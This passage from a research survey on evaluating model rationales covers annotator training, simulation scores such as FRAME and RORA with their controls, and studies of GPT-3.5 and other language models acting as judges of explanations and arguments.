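Training can greatly increase agreement. Huang and colleagues showed the students low-, moderate- and high-quality examples from each dataset, then gave them a ten-question test with a pass mark of nine. Seven of the eight candidates passed, one on the second attempt. Three of the seven then rated each of 300 explanations, and alpha rose from 0.14 to 0.72.

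It would take about 48 of the original crowd workers to match the reliability of three trained students, according to the Spearman–Brown formula with alpha as a rough value for ρ. The students cost $450 for 30 hours of work, or 50 cents per rating. Crowd workers would have been cheaper only at less than about 3 cents per rating.

However, some of the improvement may come from teaching judges to apply the researchers' standard. The students learned which explanations counted as good and could take part only if they reproduced those judgments. This approach suits a fairly objective quality, such as whether an explanation adds information, but it is less suitable for learning what ordinary readers find convincing, because training may remove the differences of opinion that the study should measure. Chiang and Lee's experiments showed that instructions to annotators raise the same problem.

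### Simulation and its controls

Forward simulation has an advantage over ratings because each guess is either right or wrong. Researchers can spot a careless judge without assuming that the majority is correct, and they don't have to worry about one person giving a 4 where another would give a 3.

But a high score means little unless researchers know how well people would have guessed anyway. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, therefore define the score for a rationale r as a difference:

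score = accuracy with the text and r − accuracy with the text alone

Both accuracies must be measured against the model's prediction. The 92.0% in the UNIREX study was measured against the target label, so it can't serve as the baseline. But the researchers could rescore the same 250 guesses against each model's predictions, which would give every method its own baseline without new judgements.

A rationale can score well just by giving away the answer, even when a baseline is subtracted from its score. *FRAME* uses the model's predicted label as the best possible rationale, because nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. This makes sense as a test of consistency, but the label "negative" doesn't explain why a review is negative.

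*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can distort automatic versions of the score, in which a language model does the guessing. One question in the paper is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The annotated rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared it with three alternatives: the sentence "The answer is True", the question and answer rewritten as a statement, and the annotated rationale followed by "The answer is True".

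| Rationale | Gain in a model's accuracy | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| Annotated, plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.376 | 0.043 |
| Only the answer | 0.406 | 0.038 |

A rationale that contained only the answer improved the model's accuracy almost three times as much as the annotated one. RORA, the researchers' own score, uses a model trained to ignore the words that leak the answer. It ranks the annotated rationales well above the answer-only ones. The two scores are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

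The leaks may matter less when researchers compare real systems. Both scores ranked rationales from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 in the same order as human judges did. But people would presumably guess correctly from "The answer is True" too, so a human simulation needs the same controls. Each one rules out a different explanation of the result:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
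| No rationale | People could do the task just as well without help |
| Random rationale | Any highlighted or added text would have had the same effect |
| Bare restatement of the answer | The rationale helped only by giving the answer away |
| Annotated rationale | A low score reflects a hard task or a harsh scale, not a bad machine rationale |

Existing annotations are therefore useful even to a group that runs a new study. DLM-FP's highlights received an average rating of 3.96, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the same judges gave the annotated highlights 4.00. Machine rationales can score higher than annotated ones, though. In *RORA*, GPT-4's rationales scored 0.283, more than twice as high as the annotated ones, which listed facts without spelling out the reasoning.

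Random highlights would have been especially useful in the UNIREX study, where they could have shown whether any highlighting distracts people on this task.

### Language models as judges

A language model can rate rationales at almost no cost and without comparing them to a reference. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, to rate the same 300 explanations that the trained students had rated. The model's ratings took two hours and cost $2. The explanations came from e-SNLI, from fact-checking articles about political claims, and from a dataset that explains why certain posts are implicitly hateful.

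The researchers compared the model's ratings with the students' on the original seven-point scale and on scales with two or three levels. The table gives the weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each level, weighted by how common the level is. The number in brackets is the gain over always choosing the most common level.

| Explanations and quality | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
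|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, informativeness | 0.88 (+0.28) | 0.64 (+0.34) | 0.36 (+0.26) |
| e-SNLI, clarity | 0.85 (+0.18) | 0.77 (+0.34) | 0.51 (+0.35) |
| Fact-checking, informativeness | 0.97 (+0.09) | 0.84 (+0.07) | 0.53 (+0.21) |
| Fact-checking, clarity | 1.00 (+0.09) | 0.90 (+0.06) | 0.58 (+0.08) |
| Hateful posts, informativeness | 0.97 (+0.01) | 0.87 (+0.13) | 0.58 (+0.30) |
| Hateful posts, clarity | 0.95 (−0.01) | 0.81 (+0.10) | 0.46 (+0.23) |

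Huang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people well on coarse scales and less well on fine ones. The two-level results are less impressive than they look because the students rated most explanations as good. For the hateful posts, a program that called every explanation good would have done about as well. On the seven-level scale, the model matched the students' exact ratings of explanations for these posts more often than the baseline did, but its typical error was slightly larger.

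GPT-3.5 did better when it compared two explanations. Measured against the students' earlier ratings, its F1 was about 5 points lower than the students' own for choosing the more informative explanation and about 3 points higher for choosing the clearer one. The model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. People wrote most of the explanations, so the study doesn't show how well a model judges machine-written ones.

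More recently, Palta and colleagues gave their questions and arguments to 17 language models, eight from OpenAI and nine from other developers, and collected 13,600 ratings. The table below shows the averages for the OpenAI models. Its first row is again calculated from the reported changes.

| Average rating by OpenAI models | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
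|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 3.99 | 2.26 | 4.30 | 2.24 |
| Argument for the answer | 4.25 | 3.14 | 4.55 | 3.27 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.28 | 1.52 | 2.56 | 1.48 |
| Both arguments | 3.38 | 2.42 | 3.76 | 2.49 |

Without arguments, the models' averages were within 0.2 points of people's. With a single argument, they differed by 0.3 to 0.7 points, always in the direction of the argument. Models that seem to share people's judgement of an answer can therefore differ from people after reading a rationale, and a judge of rationales has to read them. The averages were close again when the models saw both arguments, so giving a model judge the opposing argument as well may help.

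Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers about twice as much as they raised people's. This was also true of the models from other developers, whose ratings rose by 0.82 and 0.92 points, compared with 0.47 and 0.45 for people. Averaging the ratings of several models would probably not remove an error that they share.

Language models may also favour their own text, as earlier research cited by Palta and colleagues found. Palta and colleagues suggest that this is why OpenAI's models responded more strongly to GPT-4o's arguments than other developers' models did. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI's models reacted more to arguments against an answer, but the two groups reacted about equally to arguments for it. The groups also differ in other ways, since several of the other developers' models are quite small.

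The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. A group that wants to use a model as a judge would have to compare the model's judgments with people's on the kind of rationale it will assess, including persuasive rationales for wrong answers. That check requires a human study, but the group could then use the model for later comparisons of similar rationales.
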